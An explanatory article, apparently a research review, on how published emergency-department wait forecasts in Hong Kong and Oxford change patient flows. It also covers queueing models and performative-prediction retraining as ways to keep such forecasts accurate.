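Researchers usually test a forecasting method on past records and report one number for its error. Zou and colleagues measured the error at each level of take-up. They used the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses heavy weight.

Regression and the neural network had the lowest RMSE of the six practical methods, and their RMSE hardly changed as take-up rose. For the other four, it fell at first and then rose. The fall probably occurs because a few users even out the queues, so waits vary less and a figure from two hours ago is closer to the present one. With many users, the queues change quickly in response to the display, and old figures become less accurate.

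A rolling average that did fairly well on Hong Kong's 2019 records, when about 3% of patients used the display, could therefore do much worse if 60% used it, even with no change to the method. The regression's advantage over the rolling average would also be larger than it was on those records, because the gap widens at high take-up.

The study also divides the RMSE by the mean wait, which can be misleading. If the error stayed at 30 minutes while the mean wait fell from 78 minutes to 56, the relative error would rise from 38% to 54%, and the forecast would look worse just because waits were shorter.

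### How often the display needs updating

For the perfect forecast, regression and the neural network, updating every 5 minutes performed within 2% of updating continuously. With 30-minute updates, the mean wait under the neural network's forecasts fell at first and then rose slightly as take-up grew.

The three EDs together receive about 25 walk-in patients an hour, averaged over the day. If all of them act on the forecasts, about two people use each figure when it changes every 5 minutes, and about twelve when it changes every 30. Ruttonjee normally takes an hour and a half to receive twelve patients, so if all twelve went there, a forecast that was right for the first could be badly wrong for the last. If only 20% of patients act on the forecasts, two or three people use each half-hourly figure, and the update interval matters much less.

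For the summaries of past waits, the rise at high take-up was far steeper. Faster updates did not prevent it, because each new figure was still based on old waits. Hong Kong's display at times used older waits than the simulation did. The Hospital Authority (2017) described a window that lengthened from three hours to six between 3 a.m. and 9 a.m., whereas Zou and colleagues used three hours throughout. At 8 a.m., just before the morning gets busy, the published figure still included patients who had seen a doctor soon after 2 a.m.

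### What Hong Kong could gain from a better display

Park and colleagues used simulations to study how Hong Kong could improve its display. Their simulated users follow a choice rule fitted to real patients' choices in the 2019 records, and read the published waits half an hour before they arrive. In the preprint, take-up rises in proportion across the triage categories, so when every non-urgent patient uses the display, 65% of semi-urgent and 17% of urgent patients do too.

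The preprint's curves are also U-shaped. With the three-hour window, the mean wait and the number of patients who left without being seen fell until take-up reached roughly 20–30%, then rose. Shortening the window to two hours or one helped more as take-up increased. At 2019 take-up, a shorter window made no noticeable difference because so few patients were reacting to the old figures.

In the published version, raising take-up to 15% and cutting the window to one hour together reduced the mean wait by 4.6%, a little under four minutes, and the number of people who left without being seen by 8.5%. The preprint reported reductions of 1.4% and 11.5% for almost the same change, so the size of the gain seems sensitive to details of the model, though it is small in both versions. Zou and colleagues found a 9% shorter mean wait at only 10% take-up, with a three-hour window.

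Using the median instead of the 95th percentile helped further, as did a forecast based on how crowded each ED is now. At hospital A, the median would cut the false gap from 85 minutes to 35, and the one-hour window would cut it to 10. The shorter window and the forecast also still worked well as take-up grew.

Park and colleagues also point out that old figures can unfairly leave people who check them worse off than those who don't. The people who check travel further and arrive along with everyone else who read the same number, while a neighbour who went to the nearest ED benefits from their absence.

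### Busy networks and unequal hospitals

Hong Kong Island is one network with one level of crowding, but Dong and colleagues varied the network in the numerical experiments in *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*. They found four factors that limit how well published waits can coordinate neighbouring hospitals: how sensitive patients are to waits, how heavily loaded the hospitals are, how much the hospitals differ and how they estimate the published wait.

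Load matters because a quiet network has little to gain. In the example of the two hospitals with one doctor each, sharing patients perfectly saves 27 minutes when each receives 5 an hour, but only 7 minutes when each receives 3, and few people would cross a city for that. When every hospital is full, the display can't direct patients to spare capacity, though they can still even out the lines.

Hospital size matters because patients see the posted wait but not the hospital's capacity. Ruttonjee receives about 8 patients an hour and each of the other two about 14. A short posted wait attracts as many people to a small hospital as to a large one, and the small hospital takes much longer to treat them. Unlike an average of past waits, a forecast of the wait patients will face on arrival could account for this.

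The estimation method matters because of the delay it adds. Dong and colleagues found that historical averages caused harm, which agrees with both Hong Kong simulations. Dong's team varied how strongly patients react to a given wait, while Zou and colleagues varied how many react, but the two changes affect the queues in much the same way.

### How firm is the 20% figure?

Zou and colleagues call 20% a benchmark for administrators and warn against marketing that would push take-up beyond it while the forecasts remain poor. Their simulation included take-up of 10%, 20% and 40% but nothing in between, so waits could be shortest at any take-up between 10% and 40%. The benchmark probably marks the take-up at which waits stop falling, and waits would exceed their level without a display only at some higher take-up.

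Take-up would have to rise six- or sevenfold to reach 20%, which is possible. In the London, Ontario, survey, about 19% of the patients who knew about the website had used it to choose a hospital. If Hong Kong's patients were similar and all of them knew about the display, take-up would be close to the supposed turning point.

The simulated users in Zou and colleagues count a minute of posted wait the same as a minute on the bus. Real users in Hong Kong gave travel more weight. Park and colleagues estimated that they would travel an extra 4.8 km to save a posted hour, so each kilometre weighed as much as 12.5 posted minutes, although it takes only 4 minutes to travel at 15 km an hour from door to door.

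In a hypothetical case, users are spread evenly along a straight 10 km road with a hospital at each end. When one hospital posts a wait half an hour longer than the other, about 38% of users switch hospital if they minimise total time, but only about 12% do if they behave like the patients in the records. If the number who switch were all that mattered, a turning point of 20% for time-minimisers would become about 60% for real patients.

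The simulation by Park and colleagues used the weaker reaction and still had its turning point at 20–30%, so something else must bring the turning point back down. Their users read information that is half an hour old on arrival, which adds to the delay. The gains are also so small, about a minute in the preprint, that the bottom of the curve is hard to locate. The two results are not independent, because they use the same hospitals, the same year of records and the same three-hour percentile, and Huiyin Ouyang worked on both.

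Real users may have discounted the posted wait because it was too high. It averaged 2.7 hours in 2019, about twice the mean wait of 80 minutes, so a one-hour difference in posted waits might have meant a half-hour difference in actual waits. Users who take the 95th percentile at face value, as in the simulation by Zou and colleagues, do more harm than users who have learned to distrust it.

Zou and colleagues also tried a rule under which users go to a more distant ED only if it saves them at least 15 or 30 minutes in total. This threshold prevents switching for small savings, but posted gaps can be far larger. On one cold night in 2026, according to The Standard, the Hospital Authority's website showed waits for less urgent patients of 7.5 hours at Queen Mary, 4.5 at Ruttonjee and 3 at Pamela Youde Nethersole Eastern. Almost any user would switch to save four and a half hours, with or without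 a threshold. Queen Mary had the shortest mean wait of the three in 2019.

Both simulations put all patients in one line. If each category takes equally long to treat, treating urgent patients first does not change the mean wait across all patients for a given stream of arrivals. It shortens the wait for urgent patients and lengthens it for the others, who are the most likely to use the display.

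Suppose a hospital can treat 6 patients an hour and 2 urgent ones arrive each hour. That leaves capacity for 4 less urgent patients an hour, so each one in line adds 15 minutes to the next one's wait instead of 10. The same number of users would then cause a 50% larger swing in their own waits. By itself, this would lower a turning point of 20% to about 13%.

The simulated patients all go to one of the three EDs, however long the posted waits. In Niagara, Strobel found that longer displayed waits left fewer people waiting, especially at urgent care sites. If some patients stay home, the queues should be steadier, because a patient who avoids A and goes to B changes the difference between the two lines by two people, while one who stays home changes it by one. If half of those who avoided a crowded ED stayed home, the feedback would be about three-quarters as strong, and the turning point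 would rise from 20% to about 27%. Waits would also be shorter overall, though some of the reduction might come from people who needed care staying away.

Hong Kong's 18 public EDs had 913,248 visits in the first half of 2026, 3.9% fewer than a year earlier, according to *Fee reforms are working* (2026), a government news report. At that rate the year's total would be about 12% below 2019's. The share of urgent patients treated within 30 minutes rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. The government credits the new fees, but the display also changed between the two periods, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the fees from that of the display. If the EDs have kept their capacity, they now run at a lower load than either simulation assumed, so both the gains from good information and the harm from bad information should be smaller.

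Hong Kong has also replaced the display that both simulations tested. The new page shows a median wait and a higher one. According to the Hospital Authority's *Data Specification for Accident and Emergency Waiting Time*, both are estimates of the wait on arrival, rounded up to the next half hour for semi-urgent and non-urgent patients. Adding the median is close to what Park and colleagues recommended, but its effect will depend on which figure patients compare, because the higher one still makes the gap between hospitals look wider.

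## How does the feedback travel through a forecasting model's inputs?

In both Hong Kong simulations, forecasts that start from the current queue kept working when many patients used them, because they rely on dynamic features. These are inputs that the software recomputes as the queue changes, such as the number of patients now waiting. A patient who picks the quieter hospital raises its count by one, so the next forecast there is higher. But the count includes only people who have already registered. A forecast for someone still at home must also allow for patients on their way, whose number depends on what the websites have been showing.

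### A forecasting model from Oxford

Arora, Taylor and Mak (2023), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department*, built a model with unusually detailed inputs. Their data covered about 335,000 visits to the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford in 2014–2018 by patients whom nurses had triaged as minor or major injuries. They fitted the model to the first four years and tested it on 2018. The mean wait from registration to treatment was 87 minutes.

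The inputs fall into five groups. Calendar inputs give the hour, weekday, month and holidays. Demographic inputs are age and sex. A staffing input counts the people on duty each hour. The largest group describes the department's workload, including the number of patients at each stage (registered, assessed, in treatment), split by urgency and by whether they came by ambulance, and the average wait at the same hour on each of the past seven days. The last group describes the patient's condition and is available only after a nurse's assessment, when the model issues a second forecast.

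The model is a quantile regression forest, which consists of many decision trees (500 in the 2020 preprint). Each tree splits past patients into groups by questions such as "were more than 15 people waiting?", and the software picks the questions that make the waits within each group most alike. Every tree uses a different random sample of patients and a random choice of inputs at each split.

To make a forecast, the software finds the group in each tree that the new patient belongs to and collects the waits of the past patients in that group. Suppose the forest has two trees. In the first, the new patient's group has waits of 40, 60, 80 and 100 minutes, so each gets a weight of a quarter. In the second, the group has waits of 60 and 120 minutes, so each gets a weight of a half. Averaging the weights over the two trees gives a mean wait of 80 minutes and a 50% chance of waiting an hour or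 less. An ordinary random forest would give only the 80-minute mean, but a quantile forest keeps the whole distribution.

In 2018, the median of this distribution missed the actual wait by 35 minutes on average. A four-hour summary of recent waits, like those many US hospitals publish, missed by 43 minutes. Linear quantile regression with the same inputs as the forest missed by 36 minutes, so most of the gain came from the inputs rather than the forest.

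### Anna's choice and the next patient's forecast

In an example in the preprint, Anna, a patient, is at home at 13:04 on 9 April 2018 and has to choose between the John Radcliffe (Hospital 1) and another public hospital in the region (Hospital 2). The software draws 500 possible travel times to each hospital, based on driving times from Google Maps. For each travel time, it works out when she would register and what the model's inputs would be at that moment, runs the forest, and adds the travel time to the forecast wait. Anna compares the two distributions of total time and picks Hospital 1.

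Once a patient registers at Hospital 1, she is one of its waiting patients, so the next patient's forecast for that hospital includes her. Arora and colleagues conclude from this that the modelling includes the feedback from patients' decisions.

They then simulated one day with 318 patients and five rules for choosing a hospital. The last column below is the mean over all patients, calculated from their figures.

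| Rule | Patients at Hospitals 1 and 2 | Mean wait at Hospital 1 | Mean wait at Hospital 2 | Mean over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 291 and 27 | 93 minutes | 23 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Shortest expected travel time | 71 and 247 | 38 minutes | 131 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Shortest expected total time | 194 and 124 | 36 minutes | 33 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Lowest 75th percentile of total time | 188 and 130 | 38 minutes | 32 minutes | 36 minutes |
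| Lowest 95th percentile of total time | 190 and 128 | 36 minutes | 32 minutes | 35 minutes |

The last two rules suit cautious patients, who care more about avoiding a very long wait than about the average wait. These rules balanced the load no better than the rule based on the mean, so this simulation provides no evidence that forecasting a full distribution spreads patients more evenly than a good single-number forecast.

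When the journal article came out, Ho-Yin Mak said in INFORMS's *Utilizing Data to Predict Hospital Wait Times* (2023) that showing forecasts can lead to "a more uniform spread of patients across the system". The simulation is weak evidence for this, partly because it compares the forecasts with an unrealistic split of patients. The researchers had no patient addresses, so they assigned postcodes at random. Hospital 1 was on average two miles closer but nearly three minutes further by car, and this small difference moved 220 of the 318 patients when the rule changed from distance to travel time. The simulated split of 291 to 27 did not match real patients, whose usable records over the five years were divided about 65% to 35% between the hospitals. The forecasts produced a split of 61% to 39%.

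### Why the simulation can't test the feedback

A patient can visit only one hospital, so nobody knows how long Anna would have waited at the other. Arora and colleagues so treated the forest's own forecasts as the true waits, and they warn that the figures are useful only for comparing the rules.

The simulation therefore has no doctors who could fall behind. If the forest predicted 30 minutes for a queue that would really take 90, the simulation would record a 30-minute wait, and the forecast would look perfect. The simulation can show where patients would go if they believed the forecasts, but not whether the forecasts would still be right once they went there.

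The waits recorded in the simulation do look too short and too regular. Hospital 1 had about 183 usable records a day in 2014–2018, with a mean wait of 87 minutes and a standard deviation of 65. On the simulated day, it received 194 patients under the expected-total-time rule. Their mean wait was 36 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15, and nobody waited more than two hours. The simulated day may have been unusually quiet, but some of the regularity must come from replacing waits with forecasts, since a forecast leaves out whatever the inputs can't predict.

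The inputs also omit Anna's decision until she registers. With a mean travel time of about 28 minutes and 318 patients a day, or about 13 an hour, roughly six patients would be on the road at any moment. Someone who opened the app at 13:10 would get a forecast that left Anna out, even though she would probably arrive first. The preprint also does not explain how an app could know at 13:04 how many people would be waiting at 13:32. In a simulation, the software can look that up, but a real app would have to predict it.

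### When the queue count is enough

There is a case in which Arora and colleagues' claim holds. Suppose a hospital treats one patient at a time in order of arrival, and each treatment takes m minutes on average. Asanjarani, Nazarathy and Taylor (2020), in *A Survey of Parameter and State Estimation in Queues*, give the expected wait of someone who arrives to find q people there as

(q − 1)m + R,

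where R is the time still needed for the patient now in treatment. In the simplest queueing model R also averages m, so the expected wait is qm. At a hospital that takes 10 minutes per patient, a newcomer who finds six people there can expect to wait an hour.

A queue of six means the same wait whether people came out of habit or because a website sent them. Publishing waits may make queues of six more or less common, but a model that has learned "ten minutes per person ahead" remains correct without adjustment.

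In machine learning, *covariate shift* means that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome does not, while *concept shift* means that the relation itself changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) applies both terms to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the data they are later tested on. One of its examples of covariate shift is a triage model that changes which patients arrive but not the link between symptoms and illnesses.

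Kulynych (2022), in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability*, gives a general condition under which a model may need no further adaptation even though it changes its surroundings. The model's inputs must form a "Markov blanket" of the outcome, a set of variables that makes all other information about the outcome redundant. The feedback then passes through the inputs. In the example, the number of people ahead is a Markov blanket for the wait, since nothing else about the hospital or its website would improve the forecast.

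Even then, the forecasting model's average error can change. With the simplest model's treatment times, the wait behind q people has a standard deviation of 10√q minutes, which is 20 minutes for a queue of 4 and 40 for a queue of 16. If publishing shortens the queues, the forecasts will look more accurate even though the forecasting model hasn't changed.

Real departments meet the condition only roughly. Urgent patients who arrive later go ahead of less urgent ones, so the wait also depends on future arrivals. With two urgent arrivals an hour, a less urgent patient with six people ahead waits 90 minutes on average, compared with 60 if there were no urgent arrivals. If the website persuaded half of those urgent patients to go elsewhere, the average wait would fall to 72 minutes, and a model fitted to the old records would overestimate it by 18 minutes. The effect is probably small, because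 ambulance crews ignore the website and urgent walk-in patients rarely use it.

A model that uses the number of people waiting when a patient arrives can miss changes in how many leave without being seen. If one in ten of the people ahead normally gives up, a queue of ten takes about 90 minutes. If a waiting-room screen showing a long wait raises that to three in ten, the queue takes about 70 minutes, but the model's input is still ten.

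Dynamic features may look better in the simulation by Zou and colleagues than they would in hospitals, because a queue count is most informative when everyone is treated in order of arrival.

### Patients on the road

The condition fails much more clearly when someone reads the forecast at home. Suppose a hospital treats six patients an hour and has four there at 6 p.m., and every patient takes half an hour to get there. Someone who leaves home at 6 p.m. will arrive behind everyone who set out between 5:30 and 6:00, and the hospital will treat three patients during the trip. The table shows three evenings on which the hospital's own inputs at 6 p.m. are identical.

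| Waits shown from 5:30 to 6:00 | On the road at 6:00 | Queue at 6:30 | Wait on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None published | 3 | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 40 minutes here, 90 at the neighbouring hospital | 6 | 7 | 70 minutes |
| 40 minutes here, 10 at the neighbouring hospital | 1 | 2 | 20 minutes |

A model fitted to records from before publication would forecast 40 minutes on all three evenings. It would be right on the first, 30 minutes too low on the second and 20 minutes too high on the third. Refitting it to newer records would not solve the problem. If the second and third kinds of evening were equally common, the best single forecast for four patients at 6 p.m. would be 45 minutes, which would be off by 25 minutes every time.

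This is concept shift, because the relation between the queue at 6 p.m. and the wait at 6:30 depends on how many people set out in between, which the websites influence. Each person in the queue at 6:30 still adds ten minutes to the wait from then. The same model can therefore be reliable on a screen at the registration desk but unreliable on a website.

Predicting a future queue is hard even without feedback. Asanjarani and colleagues explain that the forecaster needs the probability of the queue moving from its present length to every other length by the forecast time. Exact formulas exist for the simplest queue, but the calculation soon becomes intractable for more realistic ones. These probabilities depend on the arrival rate, which changes in response to the displayed forecast.

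*Multi-Delay Differential Equations* (2020) models customers who travel to a queue from several places, each with its own delay. Suppose some patients live ten minutes from the hospital and others thirty. A distant patient who leaves at 6 p.m. will arrive behind nearby patients who leave as late as 6:20. Those nearby patients may decide using the same forecast as the distant patient or a later one. To be accurate, the 6 p.m. forecast therefore has to be self-consistent, meaning that it accounts for the people it will attract.

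Hassin and Roet-Green (2018), in *On Queue-Length Information When Customers Travel to a Queue*, studied customers who anticipate this feedback. Customers check the length of the queue, then decide whether to set out, allowing for others who may already be on the way. They proved that an equilibrium exists but had to calculate it numerically, because the queue and the number of people travelling depend on each other. Customers may travel when the queue is short, stay home when it is long, and decide partly at random in between. The information was out of date by the time customers arrived, but it still helped them overall at intermediate and high congestion.

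The influence of patients already on their way to hospital depends on how many people follow the forecasts. If all of the six or so patients travelling in the Oxford simulation did so, a change in the published figures could send most of them to the same hospital. At Hong Kong's take-up of about 3%, the display would account for only 0.2 of those six patients on average, and chance would matter far more.

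### How each kind of input carries the feedback

A patient's decision to switch hospitals reaches different inputs at different times. The table lists the main inputs of the Oxford model.

| Input | When the decision reaches it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at each stage | At registration | Leaves out people on the road |
| Waits at the same hour on the past seven days | The next day, then for a week | Mixes old reactions into the normal pattern |
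| Patients who spent over 4 or 12 hours in the ED in the past day | Hours later, then for a day | Stays high after the crowd has gone |
| Hour, weekday, month and holiday | Only when someone refits the model | Describes habits from before publication |
| Staff count | Within the hour or so, through discharges | Partly measures patients, not staff |
| Age and condition | At registration and assessment | Changes mostly in mix |

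Queue counts used as an input tend to correct forecast errors. If a forecast for one hospital is too low, extra patients go there, the count rises, and the forecast rises with it. But a constant error doesn't shrink as the queue grows. Suppose the forecasts for hospital B are always 15 minutes too low and all patients go wherever the published wait is shorter. They will keep choosing B until its real wait is 15 minutes longer than hospital A's, and that gap will remain.

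Errors can grow when a forecast relies on waits from previous days. Suppose a hospital publishes the wait from the same hour yesterday, and each extra minute displayed shortens the real wait by 1.5 minutes. If the wait would settle at 60 minutes but was 70 yesterday, it will be 45 today, about 83 tomorrow and 26 the day after. Busy and quiet evenings alternate, and the swings grow until most of the people willing to switch have done so. By the same arithmetic, if the hospital publishes a seven-day average, the swings grow only if each extra minute displayed shortens the real wait by more than seven minutes. The Oxford model uses past waits as one input among dozens, so the risk of growing swings should be lower still.

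Calendar inputs contain no live information, but a model relies on them more the further ahead it forecasts. The queue at 9 p.m. is a poor guide to the wait at 7 a.m., because most of the evening's patients will have gone home by then, so the model has to rely on what 7 a.m. is usually like. If a forecast leads many people to postpone their visits until 7 a.m., the usual pattern will be wrong until someone refits the model.

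Some models use no calendar data. *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* (2026) describes one that uses only the hourly counts from the last 48 hours to predict how many people will be waiting six hours later. Hospital managers would use it to decide when to start emergency measures against crowding. Its average error was 2.5 patients in simulated data. A change in patients' habits would appear in its inputs within an hour, but the forecast would still miss any surge that a website caused in the next six hours.

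Feedback could enter the model through its staff counts, even though an evening's website traffic doesn't change the rosters. The hospital didn't give Arora and colleagues its rosters, so they counted the staff codes on discharge records. If four people are on duty but only two discharge a patient in a given hour, the count is two. The model also uses ratios of patients to staff, and eight patients for two staff suggests a much longer wait than eight for four. A quiet hospital with few discharges could therefore look understaffed, which would raise its published wait and keep more patients away. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice, and a hospital could avoid it by using its own roster data.

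### Queues the model has never met

Publishing waits can also produce situations that are missing from the training data. A random forest handles these poorly because its forecast is always an average of past waits. Suppose the longest queue in the records was 25 people and each takes ten minutes. If a published wait draws a crowd of 40, the trees group the new patient with people who arrived behind about 25 others, and the forecast is about 250 minutes instead of 400. The hospital then looks quicker than it is and attracts still more people. A linear regression on the queue count would do better here because it keeps adding ten minutes for each person beyond 25.

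In the simulation by Arora and colleagues, the travel-time rule sent 247 patients to Hospital 2, which had about 99 usable records a day. The forest predicted a mean wait of 131 minutes, which is likely far too low because the forest had no comparable days to train on. The effects of sending everyone to one hospital were therefore probably worse than the table suggests.

Unfamiliar combinations of inputs can mislead a model even when each input is within its normal range. Hospitals schedule more staff for busier hours, so long queues in the records mostly occurred when many doctors were on duty. Suppose three doctors work at noon and one at 2 a.m., and each treats two patients an hour. Twelve people waiting means a two-hour wait at noon and a six-hour wait at 2 a.m. If the records include no queue of twelve at 2 a.m., a model could easily predict a two-hour wait then too. Like Q-Lasso, the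 Oxford model gained little from the staff count, probably because the workload inputs already reflected the daily staffing pattern. Those inputs can stand in for the staff count only while patients and staff follow the same daily pattern, which a popular forecast website could disrupt.

### The missing input

The Oxford model does not use published waits as inputs. In the example with patients on the road, the three evenings differed at 6 p.m. only in the waits on display.

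Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculated the error added by leaving the published prediction out of a model's inputs. They considered an outcome that depends on the ordinary inputs plus α times the published prediction. A model fitted without the published prediction includes the effect of the old system's predictions in its estimates. When a new system publishes different predictions, the model's mean squared error grows by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions.

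Suppose each extra minute displayed shortens the real wait by 0.2 minutes, and a redesign changes the published figures by 60 minutes. The fitted model will then be off by 12 minutes, in addition to its usual error. Changes of this size do happen. The figure that Hong Kong published in 2019 was on average about twice the real mean wait, and the page that replaced it includes a median. With so few users there, the displayed figure must have almost no effect on the real wait, so a model fitted to the old records has probably lost little accuracy from the change.

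Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a prediction affects only the person it is about, as when a bank's credit score changes the interest rate on one customer's loan. In a queue, a published wait affects everyone who arrives later, so a hospital's model needs more than the figure one patient read. In the example, it needs the recent history of published waits at both hospitals, because the neighbour's figure made the difference between a 20-minute and a 70-minute wait.

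Adding the published wait to a model's inputs does not always let the model learn the display's effect. If the software calculates the display from the model's other inputs by a fixed rule, the records never contain two different displays for the same state of the queue, so a model generally can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the queue. In one experiment with partly artificial data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that including the predictions as inputs led to larger errors under a new system than leaving them out. Including them did help when the old system added random noise to its predictions, rounded them, or calculated them with a more complex formula than the one behind the outcome. Rounding helps because two nearly identical queues can then get different displays, which is how Strobel measured the effect of Niagara's website. Ordinary training was enough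 in all three cases, as long as the predictions had been saved. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, also stresses that the data must include the predictions people received. Hospitals usually keep the times of registration and treatment for every patient, but when a website replaces its figure every five minutes, the old figures are lost unless the hospital logs them.

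## How can a model be trained to allow for patients' reactions?

A hospital that logs its published waits can allow for patients' reactions in two ways. It can keep refitting the model to new records, which already include the reactions, until the forecasts stop changing. Or it can estimate how patients react and calculate a forecast that will still be right after they have reacted to it. Refitting is enough if few patients use the forecasts, but if many do, each refit can make the forecast worse unless the hospital changes its forecasts in small steps.

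### Stable and optimal models

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the study of such problems to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Most machine learning assumes that a model's forecasts leave the data unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of the data (here patients, queues and waits) once people have seen the forecasts of model θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on one record z, usually the squared error, then the performative risk is

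PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ).

This is the error the hospital will see after it publishes its forecasts. A test on past records measures a different error, because those records reflect how patients reacted to an earlier display.

A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that results from its own use. Refitting a stable model to that data gives back the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that would result from its own use.

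When a model forecasts the average wait and is scored by squared error, a stable forecast equals the average wait that results from publishing it. An optimal forecast, which has the lowest error once patients' reactions are counted, may not match that average. Suppose a hospital that can treat 6 patients an hour receives 5.5 an hour when it displays a wait of zero, and each extra hour of displayed wait reduces arrivals by half a patient an hour. Under the standard formulas for a single-server queue, the stable forecast is 53 minutes, with a root-mean-square error of 63 minutes because individual waits vary so much. If the hospital publishes 65 minutes instead, the actual average falls to 47 minutes and the error to 59. The error falls because the higher forecast turns more people away, and waits vary less when queues are shorter.

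A hospital that trained its model for the lowest performative risk could therefore end up with a display that discourages patients. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be calibrated, meaning that each forecast it gives is right on average, and still have the highest performative risk of all the models compared. Stability seems the better aim for a public display, since patients can at least rely on the forecast.

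### When repeated retraining settles

The simplest way to look for a stable model is to publish, collect new records, refit and publish again. The 2020 result is that this retraining converges if ε is less than γ/L. Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error function curves, and L measures how quickly its slope can change.

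For squared error, γ and L are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If the model is a single forecast in minutes, this means that changing the displayed time by one minute must change the real wait by less than a minute. With ε = 0.5, a forecast that starts 20 minutes from the stable one is at most 10 minutes away after one refit and 5 after two.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out the case where the average outcome is s + βh. Here h is the published forecast, s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on it, and β is the strength of the feedback. Refitting replaces h with s + βh. The stable forecast is h* = s/(1−β), and

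(s + βh) − h* = β(h − h*),

so each refit multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by β. Retraining converges only if β is between −1 and 1. Since long published waits put patients off, β is negative, and each new forecast lands on the other side of the stable one.

### Retraining in the town with two hospitals

In the town where everyone reads the display, the real gap between A's and B's waits depends on the published gap, the number of minutes by which A's published wait exceeds B's. Near the self-consistent gap of 10 minutes, the real gap is roughly 61 minutes minus 5.1 times the published one. So β is about −5.1, and retraining diverges.

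It does so quickly. Suppose the town publishes a gap of 11 minutes, only one minute too many. The real gap turns out to be 5 minutes, so the town publishes 5. The real gap is then 37 minutes, and when the town publishes 37, B receives more patients than it can treat. (Each round here lasts long enough for the queues to reach their averages.)

The remedy is to move only part of the way. If g is the published gap, G the real gap that followed and η the step, the next published gap is

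g + η(G − g).

Each update now multiplies the distance from the stable gap by 1 − η(1−β), which is 1 − 6.1η. The distance shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be less than 2/6.1, or about 0.33. Convergence is fastest at half that value, about 0.16. With η = 0.1 and no display at the start, the town gets close to the stable gap in four updates.

| Round | Published gap | Real gap |
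|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 2 | 8.0 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| 3 | 9.3 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| 4 | 9.7 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 5 | 9.9 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

The limit of 0.33 holds only near the stable gap. Further away, one hospital is almost full and its wait responds much more steeply. With a step of 0.3, the published gap would go from 0 to 24 minutes, then to 7 minutes in the other direction, then back to 69 minutes, which overloads B. Even a step of 0.1 can be too large. If the published gap started at 35 minutes, B would be nearly full and its wait would settle about 18 hours above A's. Moving a tenth of the way would then take the published gap to 75 minutes in the other direction and overload A, while a step of 0.02 would reduce it to 13 minutes. A more practical rule would be to move a tenth of the way but never by more than 5 minutes at a time.

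Small steps also make the displayed forecast less sensitive to chance. Near the stable gap, where A is less crowded than before publication, a six-month average of its wait typically misses the true mean by about 5 minutes. Full retraining would publish all of that error, while a step of one tenth would publish only half a minute of it. Hardt proves a similar result for a model that takes a small step after every record. A constant step leaves a lasting error that grows with the step, but steps that shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, eventually remove it. Refitting to the whole history instead of the latest round has much the same effect as shrinking the steps, because the tenth round then makes up only a tenth of the data.

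None of this is necessary when few people use the display. If only some of the town's patients read it and the rest follow habit, β at the self-consistent gap moves closer to zero, reaching −1 when about one patient in six uses the display. With the take-up and sensitivity estimated for Hong Kong, β is about −0.27, so ordinary retraining would cut the error by almost three-quarters each round.

### Two shortcuts and their limits

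Hardt also shows that two refits are enough to calculate β. Each refit changes the forecast by β times the previous change, so β is the ratio of the two changes. In the failed run above, the forecasts were 11, 5.2 and 37.1 minutes, so β is 31.9/(−5.8), or −5.5. The formula for the stable forecast then gives (5.2 + 5.5 × 11)/6.5 = 10.1 minutes, which is almost exactly right even though the run diverged.

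The calculation fails if something else changes between the rounds. Suppose the town publishes a gap of 10 minutes and then 11, and the real gap would otherwise go from 10 to 5. If a flu outbreak near A adds 10 minutes in the second round, the real gap goes from 10 to 15, and β appears to be +5 instead of −5. Chance can also distort the result, since it typically moves a six-month average by about 5 minutes, as much as the change the town is trying to measure.

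Hardt's other remedy is a penalty on large forecasts. With a penalty of strength δ, each refit gives (s + βh)/(1+δ), which converges if |β| < 1+δ. In the town, a penalty of 5 would be enough for convergence, but the published gap would settle at about 5.5 minutes while the real one was over 30. The hospital can correct for this by multiplying the forecast by (1+δ−β)/(1−β) if it knows β. Hardt's main claim is that retraining eventually recovers the right ranking, even where it gets the scale wrong. That is enough for a website deciding which video to put on top, but a patient weighing a 20-minute drive needs to know the difference in minutes.

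### Queues that carry over

The 2020 framework has no memory, since the data depend only on the model now in use. But a line that built up under yesterday's display can still be there today. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add this. In their version, the new distribution d′ depends on both the old distribution d and the model:

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

The "transition map" Tr is a fixed rule that determines the new distribution from the old distribution and the model. If a change of one unit in either of them shifts the new distribution by at most ε, retraining converges when ε(1 + L/γ) < 1. For squared error, the limit on ε falls from 1 to ½. For example, if the outcome is 1 + ε × (the last outcome) + ε × (the forecast), and the forecast is simply the last outcome, then each change is 2ε times the one before, so the changes shrink only when ε is below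 ½.

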